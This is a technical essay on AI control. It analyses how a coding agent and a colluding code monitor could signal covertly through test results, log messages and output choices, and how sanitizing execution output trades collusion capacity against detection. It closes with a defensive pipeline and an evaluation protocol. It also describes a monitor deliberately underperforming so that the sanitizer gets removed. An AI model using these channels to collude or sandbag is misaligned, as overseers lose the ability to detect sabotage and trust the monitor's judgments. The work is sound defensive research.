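Rerunning the same patch on the same tests gives the monitor no new information if the harness is deterministic, because the report is the same. A revised patch gives the agent a new choice. *Belief in Information Flow* discusses limits of the form "at most *k* bits leak per execution", which suit programs that must reveal something. Such a limit applies to one run, so the total can grow with every run. Ten revisions at 17.6 bits each can carry up to 176 bits, more than the run identifier could have carried.

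The total number of bits grows much more slowly if the process ends as soon as a patch passes. Suppose the monitor sees only an overall verdict for each patch. If the harness tests ten patches regardless of the results, there are 2¹⁰ possible sequences of verdicts, or 10 bits. If it stops at the first pass, the sequences differ only in which patch passed, if any, so there are 11 possibilities, or about 3.5 bits. With 100 patches, the totals are 100 bits and about 6.7 bits.

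Mestel proves that in every deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the information flow grows either in proportion to the number of steps or only with the logarithm of that number. He treats linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe, and gives an efficient method for telling which one a system has. However, even a flow that grows logarithmically can carry a short message.

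A defender can also stop the total from building up by starting a fresh monitor for each submission and withholding the earlier reports. The fresh monitor would not detect that an agent kept resubmitting the same suspicious change, so a trusted program should track resubmissions.

### Messages of one bit

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, warned that capacity, which engineers usually stated in bits per unit of time, does not by itself measure the danger of a short message. In one of their examples, a channel takes 1 unit of time to send its first bit, 2 for the second and 4 for the third, doubling each time. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 units. They proposed a "small message criterion", which takes into account how long a message is and how accurately it has to arrive.

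Residual capacity counts the total bits in a report, so it avoids the problem with averages over time. However, it does not measure how useful those bits are. A colluding monitor may need only one yes-or-no fact, whether the sabotage is real or planted, and even a single overall verdict can convey it.

Schroeder de Witt says that a limit on capacity supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not plan strategically, the two sides lack the common ground to settle on a damaging fact, or the capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact they could share. A defender cannot assume that a capable agent does not plan. The entropy condition is also very hard to meet. Suppose the fact is whether a case of sabotage seen by the monitor is real or planted. If half the cases are real, the fact has an entropy of 1 bit. If one in 1,000 is real, the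 entropy is only about 0.011 bits, and the capacity must be below that. Filling the review queue with fakes therefore makes this condition harder to meet, although it helps the defender in other ways.

Ordinary limits work much better when the damaging information is long. A 17.6-bit report cannot contain a 256-bit encryption key. It could still help an observer guess the key, but the chance of guessing correctly would remain negligible.

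### Tests that the agent did not foresee

The agent chooses the code, but a trusted party can choose the tests after the agent submits the patch. The agent then no longer controls exactly what appears in the report, which weakens the second premise.

Suppose the trusted party has a pool of 1,000 tests and draws 40 at random. If the agent plants a defect that makes one particular test fail, that test has only a 4% chance of being drawn. To have a 99% chance of causing at least one failure, the agent would have to break about 107 tests. A patch that damaged nearly 11% of the library's tested behaviour would be hard to pass off as an ordinary mistake. The agent also cannot use an exact pattern of passes and failures as a code, because it cannot know which tests will be drawn.

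A monitor that might be colluding should not choose the tests. Mestel's result covers an observer who supplies some of the inputs, and the capacity is then the largest count over all the choices the observer could make. A monitor that can run the code 100 times on inputs it chooses and see one yes-or-no answer each time could extract up to 100 bits. An untrusted monitor with free use of the sandbox is therefore the worst case. But exploring the code freely is also how an honest monitor finds bugs that nobody wrote a test for. One compromise is to let the monitor propose a general area to test and have a trusted party write the inputs.

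Selecting tests at random still leaves broad differences in behaviour visible. If the patched library mishandles all negative time offsets, almost any reasonable set of tests will reveal the defect, which the agent will also have chosen. A monitor would be of little use if it could not detect such a defect.

### Coarser results

Under the third premise, a sanitizer must keep the differences the monitor needs, but the monitor may need fewer than it gets. Reporting only the number of failures cuts the 40-test report from 40 bits to 5.4, and reporting only an overall verdict cuts it to 1. Both changes make wrongdoing harder to detect.

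*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, uses the same approach. It acknowledges that it cannot eliminate covert channels completely. An agent could still signal by choosing among several legitimate summaries, varying the length of an output, or calling or not calling an interface. For sensitive settings, the design restricts outputs to fixed schemas, templates and fields with a set list of values, and limits how often an agent can send anything. These restrictions are meant to keep any leak slow enough to model and monitor.

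The extreme version hides the results from the monitor. A trusted program could reject every patch that fails an existing test and pass the rest to the monitor, which would then read only source code. Every patch it saw would have the same test result, so the results would carry no information. The argument still holds, because this monitor no longer uses execution output as evidence. This version also relies on a fixed rule to judge the test results, and sabotage that passes all the existing tests would satisfy that rule. The rule may still be a good first step, with the monitor then receiving results only from additional tests chosen by a trusted party.

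### Noise and the square-root law

Another option is for the sanitizer to report some results wrongly on purpose. If it flips each pass or fail with a probability of 10%, each result can carry at most

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so the capacity of the 40 results falls from 40 bits to about 21. The honest evidence suffers badly. A patch that passes every test would show four false failures on average, and its report would be free of them only 1.5% of the time. The sanitizer would also have to draw the noise once and reuse it. If the monitor could request three independently altered reports and go by the majority, the error rate for each test would fall from 10% to 2.8%.

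Research suggests that noise is more effective against steganography without a shared key. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent material that hides the message. If the cover becomes 100 times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so the fraction of the cover he has to corrupt falls by a factor of about ten or more. Spreading a message over more material therefore makes it easier to disrupt, even if the message is short and the warden adds errors at random. Li and Craver conclude that an active warden can indefinitely prevent two parties from making first contact, and they question whether a truly supraliminal channel can exist.

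The law does not apply if the sender and receiver share a secret key in advance. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, by Craver, Li and Yu, explains why the key matters in a channel where every message must look like random coin flips. Without a key, the sender cannot add error correction or mark where a message starts, because the warden would recognise the structure. Most transmissions then have one or two fragile bits, and a warden who knows the coding method can ruin a message by flipping them. With a key, the two sides can disguise both the error correction and the markers, which makes communication simple.

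It is unclear whether an agent and its monitor share the equivalent of a secret key. Two copies of one model share everything they learned in training, but this knowledge is not secret in the strict sense, because the developers can run more copies. However, Schroeder de Witt argues that an outsider who cannot rerun the learning process generally cannot predict or reproduce the conventions it produced. A defender should therefore not rely on the square-root law when the agent and monitor are closely related. The law also gives no protection if the sanitizer reports every result truthfully, because the warden then adds no errors.

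### The price of a visible defect

An agent that signals through failed tests makes its patch less likely to be approved. If the harness rejects every patch that fails an existing test, the only one of the 821 patterns that can accompany an approved patch is the one in which every test passes, and a pattern that never varies carries no signal. The agent could still signal through an earlier patch that it expected to be rejected, but a fresh monitor would never see that patch's report.

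Behaviour is easier to vary when the variation breaks nothing. The fixed form from the 40-test run lists which of the log messages already in the source code appeared. If there are 20 such messages and the patch can trigger any combination of them, the list can carry 20 bits without making a test fail, which is more than the failures and error classes carry together. A defender worried about covert signals should therefore cut down the log field before the test results, even though the log field may look less important.

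An agent that signals often also risks detection, because its reports may differ statistically from honest ones. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies a principle from steganography theory to AI agents: the more coordinated behaviour differs from innocent behaviour, the easier it is to detect, and agents can reduce the difference only by communicating less. In the example where 95% of honest patches pass every test, suppose the remaining 5% are spread evenly over the other 820 patterns. An agent that matched these frequencies exactly could send at most about 0.77 bits per report on average, compared with 9.7 bits if it used all 821 patterns equally often.

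This constraint is weakest in the most dangerous case, when an agent signals in only one patch out of thousands. A defender needs many reports to notice that failures have become slightly more common or fall in unusual places, so a statistical test would have almost nothing to detect.

### Shared conventions

A signal works only if the monitor interprets it as the agent intended. The 821 failure patterns could have many meanings, and two models that have never communicated have no obvious reason to pick the same one. Schroeder de Witt expects them to rely on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out to both models because of their shared knowledge of the world. Even for a yes-or-no message, the monitor has to distinguish a signal from an unintentional bug that could produce the same report.

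Evidence that models can form conventions is now fairly strong for some models and absent for others. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some pairs of recent models learned over repeated exchanges to share a secret with almost perfect accuracy. Other pairs stayed near chance, as did most receivers without a history of those exchanges. The models passed the secret in written messages, so the result does not show that a model would signal through the behaviour of its code. Both sides also learned after each exchange whether they had succeeded. A test harness can prevent this by withholding the monitor's verdicts from the agent and the outcomes of earlier patches from the monitor, so that neither can learn from experience what the other's choices mean.

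## How much evidence of wrongdoing sanitization removes

Fields such as free-text log lines and exact values give an agent the most room to signal, but they may also hold the only visible evidence that a patch does something harmful. A defender therefore needs to know how much sanitizing the output reduces a monitor's ability to detect harmful code.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

Detection-relevant information is the part of an output that helps tell harmful code from harmless code. Let *Y* be whether a patch is harmful, *O* the raw output and *S* the sanitized output. The mutual information I(*Y*; *O*) is then how much the raw output reveals about harm. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state a theorem called the data processing inequality: computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else.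 For a sanitizer, this means

I(*Y*; *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *O*).

The sanitizer computes *S* from *O* alone, so anyone who already has *O* learns nothing more from *S*. The loss is

I(*Y*; *O*) − I(*Y*; *S*) = I(*Y*; *O* | *S*),

which is the information about harm that the raw output would still give someone who had already read the sanitized version. Deleting a random process number loses nothing, but deleting a log line that only sabotaged code prints could lose a great deal.

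A sanitizer that consults other sources can add information. In the summary of the 40-test run, the line "not in the test file" came from comparing the output with the original tests. The inequality still holds if *O* includes the test file as well as the output.

Mutual information also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a known public key. The encrypted and plain texts contain the same information, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but any real reader would predict far more from the plain text. They therefore define usable information, which depends on the reader. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and let H_V(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average prediction error that any of those methods achieves after reading *X*. (The error is the negative logarithm of the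 probability given to the right answer.) The usable information in *X* is

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*),

where H_V(*Y*) is the lowest error without reading *X*. Decrypting a text increases its usable information. Sanitizing may do the same, for example by moving two failed tests from the middle of a 10,000-line log to the top of a short report. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, such a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so the data processing inequality still holds.

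Xu and colleagues assume that a reader can always ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. The corresponding measure for a single input can still be negative, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the model then predicts better by ignoring that input. A monitor that falls for a prompt injection has failed to ignore its input, so it could do worse with raw output than with no output.

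Sanitizing could improve or harm detection. No published experiment appears to have tested the same monitor on both raw and sanitized execution output. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of classifiers that judge commands, coding agents with shortened histories, and programs that search logs for faults or attacks.

### A classifier that sees no tool output

The closest existing comparison is Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier judges a coding agent's proposed commands using only those commands and the user's messages. The classifier does not run code, and it never sees tool results, so it is not exposed to any hostile text in them. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

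Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. If a file contains an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address, the classifier can block the agent's command without seeing the file. Without the results, however, the classifier cannot trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up.

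When Anthropic also showed the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. Because Anthropic added both at once, the result does not show whether the tool results alone did any harm. The test set was also small, with 52 actions.

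A version of the monitor given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but removing everything else made it block actions users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the system as of August. Probes still scan tool results for hostile text and a classifier still judges actions, but the announcement does not state whether the classifier's input still excludes those results. The classifier does receive new facts, such as the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code.

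Anthropic added this context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement may have come from new data-handling rules that Anthropic added at the same time. But the result suggests that a few well-chosen facts can help a classifier that doesn't see the full output. A sanitizer that builds its report from allowed fields also passes on selected facts instead of the full output.

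Auto mode has an easier task than a code monitor in one respect, because a dangerous command often looks dangerous before it runs. Sabotage in a date library may be visible only when the library runs, so withholding execution results would probably hurt a code monitor more than it hurts auto mode.

### Coding agents with masked or summarized output

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) studied how much tool output a coding agent needs to keep. In preliminary tests of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, tool output made up about 84% of the text in an average turn. The researchers then ran SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. In the first, the agent kept its full history. In the second, a program replaced tool output more than ten turns old with a placeholder. In the third, a model summarized older turns in batches of 21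 and left the latest ten intact.

| Model | Tasks solved, full history | Old output masked | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Masking and summarizing each cut costs by roughly half for most models. The success rate changed significantly only for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking (a mode in which the model reasons before acting). Both methods lowered that model's success rate, and summarizing lowered it more.

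Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. A sanitizer that summarizes output might make a bad patch look better than it is, as aggressive paraphrasing did for bad loan applications in Anwar and colleagues' experiment.

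Unlike a monitor behind a sanitizer, these agents read each output in full when it arrived and could rerun a command if they needed to. The results therefore suggest that agents can discard much of their tool output after reading it, but not that they could work without ever seeing it. The right amount to keep also depended on the system. On another coding agent, OpenHands, a ten-turn window drastically reduced performance, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers tuned the window.

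### Log messages that lose a key word

Studies of system logs show more directly what a fixed form removes. Researchers looking for hardware faults and other anomalies in logs often start by reducing each message to a template. A log parser keeps the fixed words and replaces the variable parts with a wildcard, so "Deleting block 1781" becomes "Deleting block \*". A parser that mistakes a fixed word for a variable gives messages with different meanings the same template, while the opposite mistake gives equivalent messages different templates.

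Le and Zhang (2021), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing*, found two errors in how Drain, a widely used parser, handled logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. The logs contain 4.7 million messages, of which 348,460 are anomalies. Drain turned both "machine check enable", which is normal, and "machine check interrupt", which is an anomaly, into "machine check \*". It also merged several kinds of messages that began with "floating point", although only one kind was an anomaly. These two templates covered about 13,000 messages. When Le and Zhang corrected the parsing errors by hand, the scores of two anomaly detectors improved by an average of 25% and 29%.

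They then trained their own detector on three versions of each log: numbers standing for the templates, the text of the templates, and the text of the unparsed messages. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Log | Template numbers | Template text | Message text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
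| Thunderbird, a supercomputer | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Spirit, a supercomputer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| HDFS, a distributed file system | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On the Blue Gene/L logs, the detector caught 98% of anomalies when it read the message text, 88% when it read the template text and 30% when it read the template numbers. Parsing reduced detection much less on the Spirit and HDFS logs. The Drain parser made almost no errors on Spirit, and HDFS has only 29 types of event.

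Template numbers and template text contain the same information in the sense of the data processing inequality, because each number stands for exactly one template. An agent could therefore send the same number of bits through either. The text was still more usable for the monitor, probably because a new template has an unfamiliar number but often contains familiar words. The fixed report for the 40-test run contains only "known messages: 12", so the monitor has to look up the message. The report should print the original wording instead, which would add nothing to the residual capacity.

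Le and Zhang removed numbers and punctuation from the message text, but their detector still scored at least 0.96 on every log. This suggests that numbers were not essential for finding these faults. They may matter more for finding malicious code, where the harm can lie in the exact file or machine that the code accesses. *LogICL* (2025), a method for detecting anomalies in unfamiliar systems, keeps details such as network addresses because discarding them loses information useful for detection.

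*Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that parsing logs can introduce errors and lose meaning, and evaluates language models as an alternative. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) still uses templates but warns that one template can correspond to several labels, which worsens detection.

### Accuracy and distinguishability

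A parser can be inaccurate and still preserve the evidence that a detector needs. In *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023), Khan, Shin and colleagues combined 13 parsers with seven detectors and checked the parsers' templates against the programs' source code. They found no strong correlation between parsing accuracy and detection performance. For example, two parsers grouped 37% and 40% of HDFS messages correctly, but the same detector scored 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other. One possible reason is that parsing accuracy counts every message equally, even though detection may depend on only a few.

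Khan and colleagues found that a property called distinguishability mattered more. Let *L*ₙ be the set of normal logs, *L*ₐ the set of abnormal logs, and τ the function that rewrites each log as a sequence of templates. The parser distinguishes the two sets if

τ(*L*ₙ) ∩ τ(*L*ₐ) = ∅,

meaning that no normal log becomes identical to an abnormal one. For a sanitizer, the equivalent requirement is that no group of merged outputs contains both harmful and harmless cases.

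The researchers took parsing results in which no normal log matched an abnormal one and merged the most common templates until at least one pair matched. For results that already contained such matches, they removed the few logs responsible. They then compared detection on the two versions. On HDFS, making some normal and abnormal logs indistinguishable lowered the average F1 score of one neural detector, PLELog, from 0.64 to 0.23 and that of another, DeepLog, from 0.68 to 0.51. The score of an older method, the support vector machine, fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The largest single drop on HDFS was 0.81. One drop on logs from Hadoop, a data-processing system, was 0.90, but that test set contained only 11 logs.

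Keeping every difference can also hurt detection. One parser produced 39,998 templates for HDFS logs that had only 26. Almost every template appeared only in normal logs or only in abnormal ones, but most detectors still did badly, probably because they had too many features to learn from. A sanitizer should therefore keep only the differences that help detection.

Harmful outputs are harder to keep distinguishable from harmless ones when an agent produces them than when a hardware fault does. A fault does not influence the parser, but an agent that knows the sanitizer's rules might write sabotage whose output the sanitizer groups with a common harmless output. One such group could be enough to hide the sabotage, so tests on accidental faults may underestimate how much evidence sanitization removes.

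### Internal and external network addresses

Network addresses show how a small change to a sanitizer can preserve an important distinction. Suppose that two patches to the date library each try to open a network connection during the tests. Patch A looks for a time-zone database on the project's own network, while patch B tries to contact an unknown machine on the internet. The sandbox blocks both attempts and records them. Here is an invented version of that record, followed by two ways to sanitize it:

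```
raw record
  patch A   connect 10.0.0.12       blocked
  patch B   connect 203.0.113.40    blocked

one placeholder
  patch A   connect [address]       blocked
  patch B   connect [address]       blocked

two placeholders
  patch A   connect [internal]      blocked
  patch B   connect [external]      blocked
```

If the harness replaces every address with the same placeholder, the monitor cannot tell the patches apart. Using separate placeholders for internal and external addresses lets the monitor see that patch B tried to reach an outside machine, without showing it the address. This reveals one bit, whereas the full address has 32. If a patch makes several connections, the harness can keep the total to one bit by reporting only whether any of them was external.

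To estimate how much that bit helps a monitor, suppose a defender has 1,000 past patches that each tried to make one connection. Of these, 100 are harmful, and 80 of the harmful patches tried to reach an external address, compared with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Before reading the record, the uncertainty about whether a patch is harmful is about 0.47 bits. Learning whether the address was external reduces it by 0.21 bits, but the single placeholder doesn't reduce it at all. A monitor that flags every external connection would catch 80% of the harmful patches and flag 5% of the harmless ones. With the single placeholder, a monitor that used only this record and flagged 5% of the harmless patches would catch about 5% of the harmful ones.

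A third placeholder could mark external machines that the project already used before the patch. If 40 of the 45 harmless external connections went to such machines and none of the harmful ones did, flagging only unknown machines would catch the same 80 harmful patches with five false alarms. The defender must list the known machines before seeing the patch, and an agent might still misuse one of them.

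Research on network traffic supports keeping different addresses distinguishable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007) ran the intrusion detection system Snort on simulated traffic before and after changing one field at a time. The number of alerts fell from 81 to nine when they replaced every source address with one value, and the same happened with destination addresses. Changing many other fields, including checksums, made no difference. They concluded that which field they changed mattered more than how they changed it.

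A badly chosen placeholder can also create false evidence. When Lakkaraju and Slagell set every destination port to zero, Snort produced hundreds of thousands of alerts, mostly from a rule that flags traffic on port 0. A placeholder should therefore be a label that cannot be mistaken for real data.

Replacing addresses with consistent pseudonyms lost 72 of the 81 original alerts in the Snort tests, which was no better than replacing them all with a single value. This is likely because each test changed only the source or only the destination field, so the same machine had different addresses when sending and receiving. Snort may then have been unable to match the two sides of a conversation. A sanitizer that uses pseudonyms should replace each value with the same pseudonym everywhere it appears.

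Burkhart, Brauckhoff and May (2008), in *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection*, ran a detector of statistical changes on three weeks of traffic from a Swiss academic network. At a 2% false-alarm rate, replacing all addresses with one value halved the detection of scans and denial-of-service attacks in UDP traffic and reduced it even more in TCP traffic (UDP and TCP are the two main ways of sending data over the internet). Pseudonyms that kept addresses from the same network together caused no significant loss. Sudden changes in traffic volume remained as easy to detect, because the detector did not need addresses to find them.

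Language models also seem to do better with distinct placeholders. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), replacing names and other details with pseudonyms hurt performance less than deleting them or using broader categories. Telling the models that the text was anonymized did not help. The pseudonym result favours labels such as "external 1" and "external 2" over a plain "external", although the pattern of repeated labels would give the agent more room to signal.

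The harness should take addresses from the sandbox's own record, because a patch can print false ones. Monitoring research has made little use of such records. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reviews trained monitors that read an agent's tool calls and results, and notes that none of them also read the operating system's record of the same session.

### A complete pipeline

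A sanitizer need not be the only route by which evidence leads to an alarm. If the monitor is untrusted, the harness can hide details from it while trusted programs and people still use them. The following pipeline combines this idea with the earlier defences:

1. Run the patch twice in a deterministic environment without network access, using tests that a trusted party chose after the agent submitted it. If the outputs differ, withhold them and ask an investigator to find out why.
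2. Save the raw output and the sandbox's own records where neither the agent nor the monitor can read or change them.
3. Apply fixed alarm rules to the raw records. For example, send any attempt to contact an unlisted outside machine straight to the investigator. A trusted model can also read the raw output and raise alarms, but its silence should not count as approval, since hostile text may have misled it.
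4. Rebuild the test results, error types and familiar log messages from allowed fields, using fixed rules. Keep separate categories wherever past cases show that merging them would hide harm.
5. Give the trusted model only the text that the rules could not handle, and have it choose from prepared descriptions or answer "cannot tell".
6. Check the finished report against the raw output and the permitted format. If the check fails, send the patch to the investigator.
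7. Show the report and the source code to a fresh monitor, and ask for a suspicion score. Do not show the score to the agent.
8. Send the patch to the investigator if the score is above a threshold, or if the trusted model or the monitor lacks enough evidence. Also send a random sample of the patches that the monitor would approve.

The order matters because an alarm rule in step 3 can stop a patch even if the later steps remove the evidence that triggered it. The raw copy must also exist before any rewriting starts, or nobody could check for the sanitizer's mistakes.

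The investigator can be a person or a sufficiently capable trusted model, and must be able to trace each line of the report to its source. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers using language models to run networks and computer systems, warns that a summary is unsafe to act on if nobody can trace it to log lines and timestamps. The harness should store the links from each line to its source with the raw copy and leave them out of the monitor's report, since line numbers and times would give the agent more fields to manipulate.

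An untrusted monitor should not receive the raw output when it reports having too little evidence. Otherwise, a colluding monitor could bypass the sanitizer by claiming it needs more.

The random sample in step 8 helps find harm that the other steps miss. If the investigator checks 300 approved patches and finds no harmful ones, the defender can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of approved patches are harmful, provided the investigator would recognise the harm. A sample of this size would probably miss sabotage that occurs once in 10,000 patches.

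### Comparing detection at an equal false-alarm rate

A defender can measure how much evidence of wrongdoing sanitization removes by giving the same monitor the same patches in three forms: source code alone, source code with sanitized output, and source code with raw output. The monitor should read each form in a separate session so that one reading does not affect another. The harmful patches should include some whose authors knew the sanitizer's rules and tried to get around them.

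The comparison must hold the false-alarm rate constant, because a monitor can catch more harmful patches just by flagging more of everything. For example, auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage added, the system missed 17% but wrongly blocked only 0.4%. Comparing only the misses would make the first stage alone look better, although it wrongly blocked ordinary actions about 20 times as often.

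For each of the three forms, the defender should use one set of harmless patches to find the suspicion score that gives the chosen false-alarm rate, such as 2%. The defender then applies that threshold to new patches, counts how many harmful ones the monitor catches, and checks that the false-alarm rate is still close to 2%. Suppose the results for 400 harmful patches are as follows:

| What the monitor reads | Harmful patches caught | Detection rate |
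|---|---|---|
| Source code | 240 | 60% |
| Source code and sanitized output | 280 | 70% |
| Source code and raw output | 300 | 75% |

Raw output improves detection by 15 percentage points and sanitized output improves it by 10, so sanitized output keeps two thirds of the benefit. Without the first row, the defender would know that sanitizing lowered detection by 5 points but not whether the raw output had helped much.

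Suppose that, of 400 harmful patches, the monitor caught 30 only with raw output and 10 only with sanitized output. The 30 cases can show which fields the defender should restore. In the other 10, the shorter report may have been easier to read, or hostile text in the raw output may have misled the monitor. The 95% confidence interval for the loss in detection rate runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points, so even 400 patches give only a rough estimate.

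Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a larger sample. If the monitor flags 20 of 1,000 harmless patches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. A reviewer that handles 100,000 patches a day would raise 2,000 false alarms at a 2% rate, and might need a rate closer to 0.1%. Testing at 0.1% would take tens of thousands of harmless patches, and the sanitizer's effect on detection might be quite different at that rate than at 2%.

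An untrusted monitor could also distort the test by deliberately doing badly on sanitized output, so that its developers remove the sanitizer and give it raw output. The defender should therefore run the test on trusted models as well, although a weak trusted model may not show how much performance a stronger one would lose. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, the more capable models lost the most performance, so the defender should repeat the test whenever a stronger monitor replaces the old one.
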